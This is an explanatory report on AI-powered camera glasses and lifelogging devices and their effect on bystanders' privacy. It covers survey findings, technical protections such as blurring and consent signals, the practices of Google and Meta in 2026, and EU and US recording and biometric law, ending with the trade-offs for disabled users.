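*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in mainland China, of whom 232 answered as current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 as bystanders. Everyone considered the same six situations: a street trip with companions, a mall, a work meeting, a hospital consultation, a party with friends and a gym. Most ratings used a seven-point scale.

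Wearers rated recording as fairly reasonable in every setting, with averages from 4.17 in the gym to 5.92 in the street. Bystanders' concern about privacy averaged 5.07, compared with 4.59 for wearers. The gap was widest at the party with friends (0.79 points), followed by the mall (0.72), the street (0.51) and the gym (0.42). The party result matters for a personal memory because wearers may feel least need to ask friends for permission.

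The survey also covered five kinds of information that wearers could give bystanders and five protective measures. Across all situations, the groups differed significantly only on control over sharing and consent before recording. In the gym, those gaps reached 1.04 and 0.81 points. Wang and colleagues call the overall difference a "chasm", a strong word for averages about half a point apart. But sharing and consent are especially important when a device stores what it records.

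Depending on the situation, 52 to 80% of bystanders expected to avoid the camera, 26 to 51% to ask the wearer to stop, and 31 to 39% to ask for deletion. Between 10 and 15% expected to simply accept the recording, except in the professional setting, where the figure was 35%, perhaps because objecting is harder there. These are survey predictions, and fewer people may confront a stranger than say they would.

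The sample was also unusual in that more than 80% of participants had a degree and only 23.3% of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses. The situations described ordinary filming, so the survey doesn't show how people would feel about a searchable record of what they said.

### Reactions to an AI lifelogging camera

The Looki L1, a wearable camera that went on sale in August 2025, does keep such a record. For *Black Mirror?* (2026), Ma, Govers and colleagues collected 5,053 comments about it from TikTok, Xiaohongshu, Instagram and YouTube, 2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese. They used software to group the comments by topic, then read samples from each group.

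Commenters in both English and Chinese compared the camera to *Black Mirror* and *1984*, and asked whether recording people without consent was legal. Many also saw a use for it in dementia, ADHD or elder care. Some English-language commenters looked forward to using the record as evidence to win arguments with partners and friends. Chinese-language commenters more often brought up control by employers and the state.

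Ma and colleagues conclude that people worried about being recorded and also about what AI would do with the recording, such as inferring intentions. The paper gives no percentages for the themes, and people who comment on gadget videos are not a representative sample of the public, so the comments show which hopes and fears exist but not how common they are.

### What each protection removes

In a second study, Wang and colleagues asked ten pairs, each with one researcher or designer and one glasses user, to rate 12 protections. The participants judged descriptions and mock-ups, so their scores reflect expectations.

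A recording light is the most familiar protection. In the survey, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered it sufficient. Respondents complained that lights are small, hard to see in bright surroundings, easy to cover and meaningless to people who don't know the device. Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025) add that people who are distracted or have limited vision can miss the light.

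The recording light doesn't delete anything, but if Priya notices it and asks the wearer to stop recording, the system won't be able to answer "What did Priya say the job involved?" Sound alerts were more popular in the survey, supported by 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers, but interviewees thought them awkward. Repeated alerts would be hard to live with on a device that records all day.

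EgoBlur, a tool from Meta, finds and blurs faces and license plates in first-person video. A system that records the blurred video can't use a man's face to answer "Have I met this man before?" But it may still have his name and voice, and his hair and clothes can be enough to identify him in a text memory, as with the EgoLife housemates, whose faces were blurred.

SITARA, the prototype in *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026), blurs faces at capture and allows decryption with consent. Priya could agree to let the wearer see her face, but a wearer who has forgotten who Priya is may have no way to ask her.

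Consent signals let bystanders refuse recording through a gesture, a wearable marker or their phone. If a neighbor borrows the wearer's umbrella while his phone broadcasts a refusal, and the glasses leave him out, they can't later tell the wearer who has it. The signals work only if manufacturers honor them, and they require effort from people who didn't choose the device. Interviewees rated a system of permission requests highly for protection (5.6 from researchers and 5.8 from users, out of 7), but users gave it 2.6 for convenience. One interviewee pointed out that a tourist site might require negotiating with 100 people.

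BystandAR, another system that Wang and colleagues discuss, uses eye tracking and the direction of sounds to distinguish the person the wearer is interacting with from everyone else. It could hide a man at the next table, making "Who was sitting behind me when my bag disappeared?" unanswerable. It would treat Priya as part of the interaction, although talking to the wearer doesn't mean she agreed to be stored.

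Limiting audio to the wearer's speech keeps much of what other people say out of the record. In the earlier example, Maya asks, "Is it today?" and the wearer replies, "Yes, at four." The record would contain only the reply. The wearer could still look up where they had said to meet, but not what Maya had asked them to bring. But the recording can still reveal what someone else said if the wearer repeats it aloud, as in "So you're leaving your job?"

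Location limits, which would turn the camera off in places such as changing rooms, received the highest protection scores, 6.8 from researchers and 6.0 from users. The wearer then couldn't ask, "Which locker did I use?" But GPS can't distinguish floors of a building, and a user might defeat the limit by putting the phone in airplane mode.

### Products in late 2026

Only one of the devices below records automatically and builds a searchable memory. The others have cameras that work on request, or no camera.

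| Device | When the camera records | What it keeps for the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Looki L1 | When it detects a change in surroundings or activity | Short clips and daily summaries, searchable with ordinary questions |
| Google's glasses | When the wearer takes a photo or video, or asks Gemini about a scene | Saved photos and videos |
| Meta's camera glasses | When the wearer takes a photo or video, or uses a visual AI feature | Saved photos and videos |
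| Meta's Ray-Ban Audio | No camera | No pictures |

Google's glasses go on sale on December 10, 2026. Izadi (2026) announced the glasses' privacy protections on November 12 in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*. According to *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026), a light turns on for photos and videos, and sensors should block capture if someone covers the light. When the wearer asks Gemini about a scene, the glasses should redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google keeps these images out of the user's Gemini History, AI training and ad targeting. Directional microphones focus on the wearer's voice by default.

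The redaction does not apply to photos and videos that the wearer saves, according to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report on KSL. Pogorelec also stresses that the tamper detection, redaction and voice focus are design intentions, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

Other protections depend on rules. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms. Google Play bans apps that use the camera to identify faces in real time. Izadi told CNN that Google has no plans to add facial recognition, now or in the future.

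These choices protect Priya partly by preventing the wearer from keeping the memory they want. If the wearer asked Gemini about the party while Priya was in view, Gemini would receive the image without her face, and the image would not be added to the searchable history.

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) describes a camera light that is on when wearers save or stream pictures, but off when they use AI features to understand their surroundings. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, turn the light on in both cases. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that was on too often, and promises other safeguards for AI features, such as removing identifying information.

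One of Meta's examples is a visually impaired person asking the glasses where in a room they put their keys. The glasses can answer if the keys are in view, but they need a record from earlier in the day if the keys are in another room. A memory assistant is an AI feature that also saves what the camera captures, so it falls into both of Meta's categories. Applying the rule for saved pictures would keep the light on all day, and by Meta's own argument, people would probably then ignore it.

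Companies can also keep images after answering an AI request. In October 2026, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta about its glasses. Their letter, quoted in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026), cites Meta's disclosures that it may retain images from visual AI features and use them for training, sometimes with human reviewers. The senators argue that most bystanders have not consented to this, and they ask which images Meta uses for training and whether people can have their data deleted. The deadline for a reply is November 25, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026).

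Swedish journalists reported earlier in the year that contractors in Kenya were viewing intimate footage from Meta's glasses. According to Fortune (2026), the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. Wearers who opt in can't consent on behalf of the other people they record. Meta ended the contract, and more than 70 people have sued the company over the exposure of intimate images.

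Meta has also changed its products. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update blocks recording if the wearer covers the light. Meta had described similar tamper detection a year earlier, but Cole reports that people had been modifying the glasses for years to disable the light. In September, Meta introduced Ray-Ban Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera, according to *Meta's Smart Glasses PR Cleanup Campaign Is in Full Swing* (Pero, 2026).

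Even a device meant to record only on request can record at other times if its software fails. In October, some owners claimed that their Meta glasses had recorded conversations without their consent after an update. Meta told Gizmodo that it had fixed the problem but didn't explain the cause.

### A dinner recorded by a guest

Suppose the wearer has dinner at a friend's house. The glasses record two hours of conversation, and a cloud model writes down that Priya, another guest, is being treated for depression. The wearer wants the record only for personal use. Whether this is legal depends on where the dinner takes place and what happens to the data.

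In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". A private record of a private dinner has a good claim to this exemption, but two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice on the same exemption in an older law show its limits. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court held that the exemption did not cover a church volunteer in Sweden who had published information about colleagues on the open web. In *Ryneš* (2014), it reached the same conclusion about a fixed home security camera that also filmed a public street.

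The exemption would therefore not cover a wearer who posts footage of the dinner online. It might not cover filming the walk home either, which is a problem for a device meant to record all day. Neither legal case involved glasses, and a court could treat a passing view differently from constant surveillance of one street.

Without the exemption, the wearer would need a legal basis for keeping the data and would generally have to inform the other guests. Priya could ask the wearer to give her a copy of her data or delete it. The entry about her depression is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The household exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the memory service. If that company trains a model on data from the dinner, it needs its own legal basis for using Priya's data. National law can add limits. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to record someone's private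 speech without authorization.

In the United States, federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation they take part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or another wrong. In a state with the same rule, such as New York, someone wearing recording glasses could record a conversation at their table. If they left the glasses running there and went to another room, they would no longer be taking part, and recording the others' private conversation could be illegal.

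California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and Illinois restricts secretly recording private conversations without everyone's consent. Both rules concern speech, so blurring someone's face would not satisfy them. A guest who announces the recording is in a stronger position than one who relies on a small recording light, because people who know they are being recorded can object or choose their words.

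A separate Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints, but not ordinary photographs. A caption naming Priya would not normally be biometric data. But if the system measured her face to recognize her next time, or made a voiceprint to identify her speech, the law could require written notice and her written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

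Where that measurement is stored can affect who is responsible. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over face and fingerprint data that stayed on users' own devices, because Apple did not control it. Keeping Priya's data on the wearer's phone might similarly protect the maker of a memory system. But unlike Apple's customers, who chose to use the feature, Priya made no such choice. The law's definition of a private entity also includes individuals, so the wearer could face a claim.

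### How much recording to allow

Disabled users have one of the strongest claims to a permissive rule. Someone with dementia, or who can't recognize faces, may need the name of the person in front of them. If they had to ask for consent first, they would reveal their disability to everyone they met. SenseCam studies also found that reviewing pictures helped some people with memory impairment, and a rule that required removing everyone else from those pictures could take away much of their meaning.

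Supporters of these systems can point out that people have always remembered dinners and written about them in diaries without asking the other guests. If the wearer could write "Priya works at the hospital" in a diary after meeting her, it is hard to see why a caption with the same words should be forbidden. The comparison is weaker for a system that keeps whole conversations, sends them to a company and makes years of them searchable. A diary writer also chooses what to include, whereas a camera can record something said in confidence that the wearer barely noticed.

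People who want tighter limits say that bystanders often can't protect themselves. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told CNN that a person may not feel safe asking a stranger to stop recording, and a worker may not want to confront their boss. Google's Juston Payne said that merely alerting bystanders can leave them wondering, "What am I meant to do now?"

Facial recognition would increase the danger. EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026) describes a New York Times report that Meta planned to let wearers identify people around them. In a March letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators asked how Meta would obtain consent from everyone whose biometric data the glasses captured. In a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), a coalition warns that immigration agents could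 use such glasses to monitor protesters and government critics, and that the glasses would put LGBTQ people at particular risk.

Many of the harms reported so far involve publication. Cole describes men who filmed massage workers while soliciting them for sex and posted the videos online. In another case, a woman received many calls because a video of her appeared with her phone number. Banning publication without consent would address these cases and still allow private recall. But it would not stop a company from training on the footage, or a wearer from identifying a stranger in the street.

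A narrower design would recognize only people who had agreed to it. The wearer could enroll Maya, close friends and a carer, while the system described everyone else as "a woman" or "a man" and stored no face or voice measurements for them. It could still find keys, passports and tablets, but it might fail to identify Priya, and a person with severe memory loss might need a broader exception. No test described here measures how much accuracy the system would lose. Wearers would still need to ask their friends, since the party was the setting where wearers in the Chinese survey most underestimated bystanders' objections.
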